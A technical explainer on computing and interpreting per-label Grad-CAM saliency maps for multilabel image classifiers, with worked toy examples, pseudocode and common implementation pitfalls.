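# Grad-CAM for multilabel image classifiers: one saliency map per label, and how far to trust it

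## Multilabel classifiers and saliency maps

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. It takes a picture and one of the classifier's labels and produces a heatmap, a coarse overlay whose warm colors mark the parts of the picture that raised the score for that label. Engineers use these heatmaps to check whether a classifier responds to the right part of a picture and, when it does not, to look for faults in the training data.

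Much of the early work on saliency maps dealt with classifiers that give each image exactly one label. But a street photograph may contain a bus, two people and a bicycle, and a medical scan may show several abnormalities or none. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, define the multilabel task as learning a function from images to vectors of zeros and ones, with one position for each label on a fixed list and a 1 where the label applies. A multilabel classifier therefore computes a separate score for each label, and a user can run Grad-CAM once for each score. What the resulting maps can mean depends a good deal on how the classifier computes those scores.

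### From an image to one score per label

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches the filter's pattern. Each filter produces a grid of these values, called a feature map or channel. Filters in the first layer work on pixels and tend to respond to edges and patches of color. Filters in later layers work on the feature maps from earlier layers, so they can respond to larger patterns such as a wheel or a face.

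The grids get smaller in deeper layers. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer typically outputs a grid of 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells, with several hundred or more channels. In a 14 × 14 grid, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, although its value also depends on a wider area around that block. Any heatmap drawn from this layer has the same coarse resolution.

The network must then turn the final feature maps into scores. A common design uses global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average and so discards the information about where in the image the pattern occurred. A linear layer follows, with one output node per label. The node for label $c$ multiplies each average $F_k$ by a learned weight $w_k^c$ and adds up the results:

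$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c$$

The raw score $z_c$ is the label's logit, and $b_c$ is a constant. All the nodes receive the same averages, so in this design two labels differ only in their weights and constants. Other networks put several fully connected layers between the feature maps and the output nodes. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced those layers in three well-known networks with global average pooling and a single linear layer. In most cases, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points.

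Developers usually build such a network from one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a single label each, and then continue the training on their own images. The first stage is called pretraining and the second fine-tuning. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used an ImageNet set with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, far more than most multilabel sets have.

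David, Pedrini and Dias (2022) describe a typical way to train a multilabel classifier in *MinMax-CAM*. They kept the pretrained convolutional layers and added global average pooling and a new linear layer with one node per label. They trained only the new layer for 30 epochs, then unfroze roughly the top 60 percent of the network and trained for up to 80 more. The lower layers kept their ImageNet filters, so a multilabel classifier built this way still relies partly on features learned from single-label photographs.

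### Softmax and sigmoid

A logit can be any real number, and two standard functions turn logits into probabilities. Softmax, the usual choice for single-label classifiers, raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over all labels, so the probabilities sum to one. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each logit $z$ independently of the others.

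Suppose a photograph shows a train and a person on the platform, and a classifier with three labels produces the logits below.

| Label | Logit | Softmax probability | Sigmoid probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 3.0 | 0.876 | 0.953 |
| person | 1.0 | 0.118 | 0.731 |
| bus | −2.0 | 0.006 | 0.119 |

Softmax gives the train most of the probability and makes the person appear unlikely, although both are in the picture. If the train's logit rises to 5.0 and the person's logit stays the same, the softmax probability for "person" falls from 0.118 to 0.018, while the sigmoid probability stays at 0.731. Softmax cannot give two labels probabilities that are both above one half, so it is a poor fit for pictures with several objects.

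Multilabel classifiers therefore normally use sigmoid nodes and train them with binary cross-entropy, a penalty computed separately for each label. The penalty is $-\log p$ when the label applies and $-\log(1-p)$ when it does not, where $p$ is the node's probability. For the photograph above, the three penalties are about 0.05, 0.31 and 0.13, and training would adjust the "person" node most because its penalty is the largest. After training, the classifier assigns every label whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would report a train and a person in this photograph. For other photographs, it could report all three labels or none.

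Sigmoid nodes do not compete for a fixed total, but their scores can still be related because the nodes share one set of feature maps and some objects often appear together in training photographs. David and colleagues give the example of dining tables and chairs in a standard dataset, where a network may learn to count signs of one as evidence for the other. They suggest that removing one object from a picture should not change an ideal classifier's score for another. In a trained classifier, however, image content outside the named object can change a label's score.

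### The usual datasets

Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, dominate the multilabel literature. Pascal VOC has 20 labels, among them train, person, bicycle and chair. Its 2007 edition contains 2,501 training images, 2,510 validation images and 4,952 test images. COCO has 80 labels and shows objects in their ordinary surroundings. Its 2017 edition has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images. Zhu and colleagues describe COCO as the most popular benchmark for multilabel classification. Both collections also record where objects are, as bounding boxes or outlines, so researchers can compare a label's heatmap with the position of the object it names.

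In chest X-rays, the usual medical example, the labels are findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and one patient may have several. Labels for whole images are much easier to collect than marks showing where each finding lies, because marking takes an expert's time.

The medical-imaging method in *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality that is present in an image and has at least one location mark. Each map is computed from that abnormality's raw logit, and training compares it only with the marks for the same abnormality. A single map for all the positive labels would not allow this comparison, because it would mix the regions of different abnormalities.

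### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of a classifier's logit with respect to the image contains one number for each pixel value, which measures how fast the logit would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, the entry for that pixel is 2. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass from the output node to the input.

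Simonyan and colleagues turned this into a picture. They began with a simple case, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. Close to any given image, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score, and its weights are the entries of the gradient. Their saliency map shows the size of the gradient entry at each pixel, taking the largest across the color channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most.

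In the same work, Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images to maximize the score of a class. They preferred logits to softmax probabilities because they found that the procedure could raise a softmax probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. Maximizing the logit kept the optimization focused on the chosen class. A sigmoid probability does not have this problem because it depends on only one logit.

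Another approach is to cover parts of the image and record how the classifier's output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. This measures the effect of a real change to the image, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a very small one. But it is slow, because the network must run again for every covered patch.

Both techniques are meant to show influence on a score, but from early on researchers also used the maps to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues expected influential pixels to coincide with the object, and they tested this by drawing bounding boxes from their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. With five guesses per image, their boxes were wrong for 46.4 percent of test images, against 29.9 percent for the winning entry, which had learned from annotated boxes. This is a respectable result for a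 network trained without boxes. However, the researchers also used a color-based segmentation method to extend the bright area of each map to the rest of the object, because a map might cover only the object's most distinctive part.

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues released in December 2015 and published in 2016, applies to networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. It multiplies each final feature map by the weight that connects it to the chosen output node, then adds the weighted maps into one coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues released in October 2016 and published in 2017, removes the restriction on how the network ends. It computes each feature map's weight from the gradient of the chosen logit, so it works on existing convolutional classifiers without retraining.

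### Three questions for one map

A reader looking at a heatmap for "train" may want to know where the train is, what the network used to compute the score, or why "train" scored higher than "bus". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first two questions. It defines localization as the agreement between the highlighted area and a box, mask or expert annotation, and faithfulness as whether the highlighted evidence matters to the model's output. The third question calls for a contrastive map. The review cites Finer-CAM, a later variant that explains why one class scored higher than a similar one.

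An image of a train on rails illustrates how the answers can differ. Zhou and colleagues showed that in a network with global average pooling, the logit is, apart from a constant, a sum of contributions from the cells of the final grid, so we can add them up by region. The figures below are invented to match the logits of the earlier example, with the simplifying assumption that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

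| Region | Contribution to "train" | Contribution to "bus" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| carriages | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| rails | 1.5 | −3.0 | 4.5 |
| everything else | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| **logit** | **3.0** | **−2.0** | **5.0** |

The network used both the carriages and the rails to reach its score of 3.0. The rails account for nearly all of the gap between "train" and "bus", because a row of windows along a painted metal side counts almost equally toward both labels. A map that highlighted the rails would fail a test against the train's outline, which covers only the carriages, but it would correctly show evidence the network used. Eshghi and colleagues note more generally that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people would not want the model to take.

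David and colleagues show a Pascal VOC photograph of a train and a person in which the CAM heatmap for "train" extends past the train's edges. The network may have used the surroundings, or the heatmap's coarse grid may have spread evidence from the train itself into neighboring cells. Comparing the heatmap with the train's outline measures how much of it falls outside the train, but doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Telling them apart requires changing the surroundings and checking whether the "train" score changes.

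Multilabel classification further complicates contrastive questions, such as why a classifier chose "train" rather than "bus". In a softmax classifier the two labels compete, because raising the score of one lowers the probability of the other. Sigmoid nodes score each label separately, so both can pass the threshold on the same photograph. One can still subtract one logit from the other and ask which regions produced the difference, but the classifier doesn't make this comparison itself, so the answer may not explain why it assigned either label.

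## How Grad-CAM computes a map for each output node

A per-node map is the Grad-CAM heatmap for one output node. To compute it, a program needs a trained convolutional classifier, an image, the node's index and a choice of convolutional layer. The program runs the classifier forward once, backpropagates from the node to the chosen layer, and combines the results using averages and sums that are easy to do by hand for a small network.

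### The steps for one label

The forward pass yields the feature maps of the chosen layer, $A^1, \dots, A^K$, and a logit for every label. The user picks a label $c$, and backpropagation computes the gradient of its logit $z_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. The entry for channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial z_c / \partial A_{ij}^k$. Backpropagation stops at the chosen layer and does not continue to the pixels.

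The program then averages the gradient over the $N$ cells of each feature map. This gives the channel weight, for which Selvaraju and colleagues use the formula

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

If every cell of channel $k$ rose by a small amount $\delta$, the logit would change by about $N\alpha_k^c\delta$. More of the channel's pattern across the image would therefore raise the label's score if the weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. If the layers between the feature maps and the logit are nonlinear, the weights hold only for small changes around this image.

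The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

For a given label, each channel has a single weight for the whole image, so all the position information in the heatmap comes from the feature maps. The feature maps are the same for every label, and only the weights change.

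Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted to see only what raises the score, and they expected the negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this choice by comparing bounding boxes drawn from the maps with ImageNet's annotated boxes. With one guess per image, the error was 59.65 percent with the ReLU and 74.98 percent without it. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps locate objects, but weaker evidence that it helps explain the classifier's output, because the negative cells also went into the logit, as evidence against the label.

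The size of the grid depends on the network. VGG-16, an older network that Selvaraju and colleagues used for many of their experiments, halves the grid four times before its last convolutional layer, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 cells. The newer ResNets halve it five times and end with 7 × 7 cells, each representing a block of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2 percent of the image. The map can miss small or thin objects at this scale. Even with 14 × 14 cells, the map for one photograph missed the bicycles, and Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin shapes.

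For display, the program enlarges the map to the size of the image and lays it over the photograph in color. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) does this with Keras, a neural network library. The code divides the map by its largest value, turns the numbers into colors from blue to red, and adds the result to the photograph at 40 percent strength. MathWorks' MATLAB function *gradCAM* can enlarge the map by bicubic interpolation, which gives smooth contours, or by the nearest-neighbor method, which leaves the cells visible as blocks. The smooth version contains no more information than the 49 or 196 numbers in the original map, although it looks more precise.

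### A dog, a cat and a sofa

This example uses a classifier with two labels, dog and cat. Its last convolutional layer outputs three 2 × 2 feature maps, which pass through global average pooling and then one linear layer without a bias. The input photograph shows a sofa across the top half, a dog on the left end of the sofa and a cat on the floor at the bottom right. The table gives invented values for the three feature maps, with their averages and their weights in the linear layer.

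| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average | Dog weight | Cat weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dog) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 (cat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 (sofa) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sofa channel has a positive weight for both labels, as might happen if many training photographs showed pets on sofas. Because all three averages are 1, the dog logit is $1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the cat logit is $-0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 1$. The sigmoid function converts each logit to a probability of 0.73, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier assigns both labels.

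For the dog map, the program computes the gradient of the dog logit. Raising one cell of channel 1 by a small amount raises the channel's average by a quarter of that amount, and the linear layer multiplies the average by 1. The gradient is therefore 0.25 in all four cells of channel 1, and likewise −0.125 in channel 2 and 0.125 in channel 3. Averaging over the cells doesn't change these values, so they are the channel weights, equal to the dog weights from the table divided by four. A common factor doesn't affect the finished heatmap, so the calculation can use 1, −0.5 and 0.5 instead.

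The top left cell is then $1 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. The top right cell contains only sofa and gets $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The bottom left cell has no activation and stays at 0. The bottom right cell, which contains the cat, gets $-0.5 \times 4 = -2$. The same calculation with the cat weights gives the cat map.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
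| dog, before ReLU | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| dog, after ReLU and division by the maximum | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| cat, before ReLU | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| cat, after ReLU and division by the maximum | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The two labels have the same logit and probability, but their maps peak in opposite corners. The empty end of the sofa is faintly colored in both maps because it contributed to both labels' scores.

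The example also helps explain a puzzling result from Selvaraju and colleagues. When they replaced every gradient entry with its absolute value, the localization error fell slightly, from 59.65 to 58.19 percent, although the maps looked somewhat worse. In the example, using absolute values changes the dog weights to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the dog map to 5, 1, 0, 2, so the cat now appears in the heatmap for "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues pointed out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so their test could hardly detect this kind of error. The error is serious for a multilabel classifier, so the sign of the gradient is worth keeping.

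### The loop over labels

Nothing in the forward pass depends on the label, so a program can run it once and reuse the results. Only the backward pass and the arithmetic after it need repeating:

```
A = convolutional_layers(image)      # feature maps: K channels, N cells each
z = output_layers(A)                 # one logit per label

for each chosen label c:
    clear the stored gradient of A
    backpropagate z[c] as far as A   # keep the forward results in memory
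    G = the stored gradient of A     # same shape as A
    for each channel k:
        alpha[k] = mean of G[k] over its N cells
    map[c] = ReLU(sum over k of alpha[k] * A[k])
    if max(map[c]) > 0:
        map[c] = map[c] / max(map[c])
    heatmap[c] = enlarge map[c] to the size of the image
```

The chosen labels are often those whose probability passes the threshold. But the loop works for any node, so an engineer can also inspect the map for a label the classifier wrongly left out.

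Neural network software records the intermediate results of the forward pass because backpropagation needs them, and usually discards them after a single backward pass. Running another backward pass for the next label would then cause an error. According to R Documentation's *autograd_backward*, which describes the R version of PyTorch, the user can set an option to keep the results. TensorFlow has a similar option for taking several gradients from one recording.

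Many ready-made programs use a simpler but slower method. The Grad-CAM code in aitlas, a toolbox for satellite images, runs a new forward pass every time the user asks for a map, so 20 labels require 20 forward passes. It also accepts a batch of images with one label for each, so a user can fill a batch with 20 copies of the same image and give each copy a different label. If the user instead passes one image with a list of 20 labels, the code returns a map for the first label only, without any warning, because it pairs images with labels in order and stops when either list runs out. The MATLAB function does accept a list of labels for one image and calculates a separate map for each.

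Eshghi and colleagues write almost the whole CAM family as the weighted sum above, with methods differing mainly in their weights and choice of layer. Grad-CAM needs much less compute than the methods that avoid gradients. Score-CAM masks the image using one feature map, runs the network again and uses the new score as that channel's weight. Ablation-CAM removes a feature map and measures the effect on the score. Both need roughly one run per channel, and a large ResNet has 2,048 channels in its last layer. But each run produces scores for all labels at once, so the compute need not grow much with the number of labels.

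### Common mistakes

Much Grad-CAM code comes from single-label classification, where it is natural to explain the highest-scoring class. If the user names no label, pytorch-grad-cam uses the highest-scoring category for each image, according to its *Introduction*. The Keras code does the same. In a multilabel setting, this default silently drops every other label that applies. In one of fchollet's examples, a network trained on ImageNet sees a photograph of a dog and a cat and gives a logit of 4.61 to "chow", a breed of dog, and 4.38 to "Egyptian cat". The default call would produce only the dog map, so fchollet passes the index of each class in turn to get both.

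Another mistake is to backpropagate all the outputs together. A gradient describes the change in a single number, so the software first has to reduce the list of logits to one number. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* explains that the gradient of several targets is calculated as the gradient of their sum. In the dog and cat example, the summed weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the resulting map of 4, 2, 0, 2 belongs to neither label. The empty end of the sofa is now as bright as the cat, because the sofa channel counts twice while the dog and cat channels partly cancel. With the 80 labels of COCO, the sum would also include logits for dozens of objects that are not in the picture.

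The aitlas code adds up logits from different images in a batch, however, and this is harmless. When the network is in evaluation mode, one image's logit doesn't depend on another image's feature maps, so the gradients stay separate.

The same mixed map can arise even when a program chooses one label at a time. In PyTorch, the backward function adds each new gradient to any gradient already stored in the variable. If the program reads the gradient of the feature maps from that variable without clearing it between labels, the dog map is correct, but the cat map is again 4, 2, 0, 2. A third label would get the sum of three gradients. This error is easy to miss because the first map is right and the later ones look plausible. Running the labels in reverse order exposes the error because correct maps don't depend on the order.

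Users may also compute gradients from the probability when they meant to use the logit. By default, the MATLAB function takes its score from the network's last layer, which may be a softmax or sigmoid layer. For a sigmoid node with probability $p$, using the probability multiplies every gradient entry by $p(1-p)$, or about 0.2 for the dog. Because this factor is the same for every entry, it cancels when the program divides the map by its maximum. It causes trouble only at extreme scores, such as a logit of 20, where 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1, the factor becomes zero, and the map is blank.

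A softmax layer distorts the map more. If the toy network used softmax, both probabilities would be one half, and the gradient of the dog probability would be proportional to the dog logit's gradient minus the cat logit's. The dog map before ReLU would be proportional to 6, 0, 0, −6. The sofa would disappear because it supports both labels equally, and the map would contrast dog with cat. To explain the dog score by itself, the program should use the logit, as Selvaraju and colleagues do. The Keras code removes the softmax from the last layer for this purpose.

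### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM after global average pooling

In the toy network, the channel weights turned out to be the weights of the linear layer divided by the number of cells. This holds for every network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Written out cell by cell, the logit of such a network is

$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k + b_c$$

The value $A_{ij}^k$ appears in this expression once, multiplied by $w_k^c/N$. Its gradient is therefore

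$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{N}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the cell, so averaging over the cells leaves it unchanged, and $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/N$. CAM uses $w_k^c$ as the channel weight. The two maps differ by the factor $1/N$, which scaling removes, and by the ReLU, which the original CAM formula doesn't include.

Selvaraju and colleagues proved this equivalence when they introduced Grad-CAM, and Draelos and Carin (2020) confirmed it with a slightly different derivation in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this type. For a multilabel ResNet, a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer is therefore a CAM map, and results about one method apply to the other. But the program must read the feature maps where they enter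 the pooling step, because the gradient can differ from cell to cell if a ReLU or a normalization layer still follows.

It follows that the cells before the ReLU add up to the logit, apart from the bias:

$$\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k = z_c - b_c$$

With the weights 0.25, −0.125 and 0.125, the dog map is 1.25, 0.25, 0, −0.5, and the four values add up to the logit of 1. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero in their networks and reported that this had little or no effect on classification. If a network keeps the bias, no cell of the map includes it, so the sum differs from the logit by that amount. The ReLU also changes the sum. It sets the −0.5 from the cat to zero, which raises the dog map's total to 1.5.

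Another consequence is that the program needs no backward pass. The channel weights are fixed when training ends and are the same for every image, so a program can read them from the linear layer. Let each row of a matrix hold one feature map, written out as a list of cells, and let each row of a second matrix hold the weights of one label. Multiplying the two gives all the per-node maps at once:

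$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0&0\\0&0&0&4\\2&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1&0&-2\\-1&1&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the result is the dog map and the bottom row the cat map. For a ResNet with 2,048 channels, 49 cells and the 80 labels of COCO, this matrix product takes about 8 million multiplications. A forward pass through a ResNet-50 takes around 4 billion, so computing all 80 maps adds almost nothing to the computation needed to classify the image. The program computes no gradients, so mistakes in handling them cannot occur. Comparing the matrix product with the output of a Grad-CAM library is a good way to test the library code.

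Zhou and colleagues showed maps of this kind for the five top-scoring classes in one photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" was strongest on the flat lower part. Both were computed from the same feature maps, so they differed only because their weights did.

Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM is in networks where the two methods are not equivalent. VGG-16 passes its final feature maps through three fully connected layers, so no single weight connects a channel with a label. To use CAM there, Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain the network, which lowered its accuracy somewhat. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the unmodified VGG-16 and compared its bounding boxes with CAM's. With one guess per image, the localization error was 56.5 percent for Grad-CAM and 57.2 percent for CAM. With five guesses, it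 was 46.4 and 45.1 percent. Neither method was clearly better at finding objects, but Grad-CAM did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. In these networks, however, Grad-CAM's channel weights depend on the image and the cells of its map need not add up to the logit, which matters when judging whether the map shows what the network used.

### The choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because they expect its channels to respond to patterns related to the labels, such as object parts, and still to record where those patterns occur. Any fully connected layers after it have no grid from which to draw a map. The choice also has a mathematical basis in networks with global average pooling, where the map is guaranteed to divide up the logit only if it is computed from the feature maps that enter the pooling step.

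Programs choose the layer in different ways. The MATLAB function picks the last layer that still has a spatial grid, but MathWorks warns that this automatic choice may be unsuitable for some networks. In pytorch-grad-cam, the user names the layer. The current package description, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, suggests the last block for a ResNet and the last module of the convolutional part for VGG. In the usual PyTorch version of VGG-16, that module is a pooling step that reduces the grid from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 cells. A user who wants the 14 × 14 map that Selvaraju and colleagues describe must choose the module before it.

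Earlier layers give sharper heatmaps because their grids are finer, for example 28 × 28 or 56 × 56 cells in VGG-16. However, their channels respond to simpler patterns that many objects share, so one weight per channel is a poor summary of the channel's effect on a logit. Suppose a channel responds to fur, with a value of 3 on both the dog and the cat. The later layers combine the fur with the shapes around it, so more fur on the dog raises the dog logit, with a gradient of 0.2, and more fur on the cat lowers it, with a gradient of −0.2. If the gradient is zero elsewhere, the average is zero and the channel contributes nothing to the dog map, although the logit is sensitive to it in both places.

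Experiments support this reasoning. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at several depths of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that localization became steadily worse toward the earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the last group of layers, where the grid keeps the same size. They failed to locate the chosen animal in earlier layers, before the network shrinks the grid to that size. These judgments are based on a few example images, not measurements over a dataset, but the decline is clear in all three networks.

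Another way to get a finer map is to modify the network. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which enlarged its final grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells, and retrained it. Localization error with five guesses fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent, though classification became slightly worse. They attributed the improvement to the finer grid, but they had also added a convolutional layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. A map made this way also explains the modified network rather than the one the user started with.

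LayerCAM, a later method that Eshghi and colleagues review, uses the same network but gives each cell its own weight, which is the gradient at that cell if positive and zero otherwise. This makes earlier layers more usable. In the fur example, LayerCAM would keep the fur on the dog and drop the fur on the cat. The pytorch-grad-cam library can also average the maps from several layers chosen by the user, which can help when it is unclear which layer works best. However, the averaged heatmap no longer corresponds to any single stage of the network's calculation, and its values no longer add up to the logit.

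## What a single map does and does not say about its label

A Grad-CAM heatmap for "dog" marks the regions that raised the dog score. It doesn't show how high the score was or whether the classifier assigned the label. Readers can mistake a bright heatmap for a confident prediction, and the usual ways of computing and displaying maps make this more likely.

### Logit or probability

As mentioned earlier, a sigmoid node's probability gives the same scaled heatmap as its logit. The reason is that the derivative of the sigmoid function is $p(1-p)$, a single positive factor for the whole image:

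$$\frac{dp_c}{dz_c} = \frac{e^{-z_c}}{(1+e^{-z_c})^2} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p_c(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The exception, a blank map at a saturated node, begins at a logit of about 17, where $1+e^{-z}$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Very negative logits cause less trouble because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near zero than near one, so the factor stays above zero down to a logit of about −87.

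Many programs, however, add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. According to *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022), a map stays below half brightness exactly when its range of values is smaller than this constant. Suppose the constant is $10^{-7}$ and the map computed from the logit peaks at about 1. The map computed from the probability then falls below half brightness when the logit is above about 16 or below about −16. Computing the map from the logit avoids this problem.

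With softmax, the choice of score changes the map itself. Raising a label's own logit raises its probability at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, and raising the logit of another label $k$ lowers it at the rate $p_c p_k$. Because the other probabilities add up to $1-p_c$, the terms can be paired:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p_c \sum_{m \neq c} p_m \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

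*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) points out that the same relation holds for whole Grad-CAM maps before the ReLU, since averaging and adding are linear. The softmax map is therefore contrastive. It subtracts the maps of all other labels from the map of the chosen label, giving the most weight to the most probable of those other labels.

Researchers disagree about whether the logit or the probability is the better score to use for softmax classifiers. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favor the probability. Their main argument is that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if the quantity varies with the input. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities but have very different logit gradients, so a user would get different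 maps for what is in effect the same classifier.

This objection does not apply to sigmoid nodes. A sigmoid probability determines its logit, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so if two sets of output layers compute the same probabilities from the same feature maps, they must also have the same logit gradients.

Lerma and Lucas concede that Grad-CAM may work better with logits even for softmax, because the gradient of a softmax probability vanishes when the network is very confident. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. But on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the logit map for "tiger cat" also covered the dog, while the probability map did not. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which adds the contrastive map to the ordinary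 one.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to perform better when explaining softmax probabilities than when explaining logits.

None of this justifies using softmax to explain a multilabel classifier. In the dog and cat example, the contrastive map leaves out the sofa, even though the sofa was real evidence for both labels.

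### Brightness

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the two usual formulas for scaling a map before display. The one used so far in this report applies a ReLU and divides by the maximum. The other, min-max scaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the difference between the maximum and minimum. Both display the highest value in every map at full brightness, however little evidence the map contains.

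Suppose the classifier from the dog and cat example has a third output node, for "horse", with weights 0.1, −1 and 0.1 on the dog, cat and sofa channels. All three channel averages are 1, so the horse logit is $0.1 - 1 + 0.1 = -0.8$. The probability is 0.31, so the classifier rejects the label at a threshold of 0.5. Leaving out the common factor of one quarter, the horse map before the ReLU is 0.6, 0.2, 0, −4, with the cells in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The next table shows the maps for the three labels after the ReLU, with the cells in the same order.

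| Label | Probability | Scaled to its own maximum | Scaled to the maximum of all three maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.73 | 1, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| cat | 0.73 | 0, 0.25, 0, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
| horse | 0.31 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.12, 0.04, 0, 0 |

When each map is scaled separately, the horse map looks almost the same as the dog map. Someone who saw only the horse map would conclude that the classifier had found a horse on the left end of the sofa.

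Min-max scaling without a ReLU is worse still. The horse map becomes 1, 0.91, 0.87, 0, so even the bottom left cell, where no channel is active, looks like strong evidence for a horse. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a single outlier can compress the other values until they seem about equally important. The outlier here is the −4.

The same problem arises when a reader compares maps for one label across several images. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) show that a classifier that distinguished cats from dogs with 99 percent accuracy produced a brighter "dog" map for an image of a cat than for a correctly classified image of a dog. They propose setting the intensity scale by the 10th and 90th percentiles of a whole dataset and keeping the negative values.

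On eight datasets, this improved the agreement between the average level of the maps and the logits by 10.7 to 64.2 percent. The improvement is useful for display but is weak evidence that the maps explain the classifier better. In a network with global average pooling, the unscaled cells add up to the logit minus the bias, so the arithmetic alone produces much of the agreement.

For a multilabel classifier, a sensible default is to show the unscaled maps of all the labels on a common scale, with each label's probability printed beside its map. The maps should come from the logits, because with maps from the probabilities the factor $p(1-p)$ would no longer cancel. A label with a probability of 0.99 would then look about 25 times dimmer than one at 0.5 with the same logit map. On a common scale, the horse map in the example is barely visible, and the reader can see from the printed 0.31 that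 the classifier rejected the label.

Even on a common scale, brightness does not measure confidence. *CAPE* (2024), which proposes a probabilistic version of CAM, notes that a shared maximum makes maps comparable across classes but that the values still express only relative importance. One reason is that the map leaves out the bias. If the horse node had a bias of 2, its probability would rise to 0.77 and the classifier would report a horse, but the map would not change.

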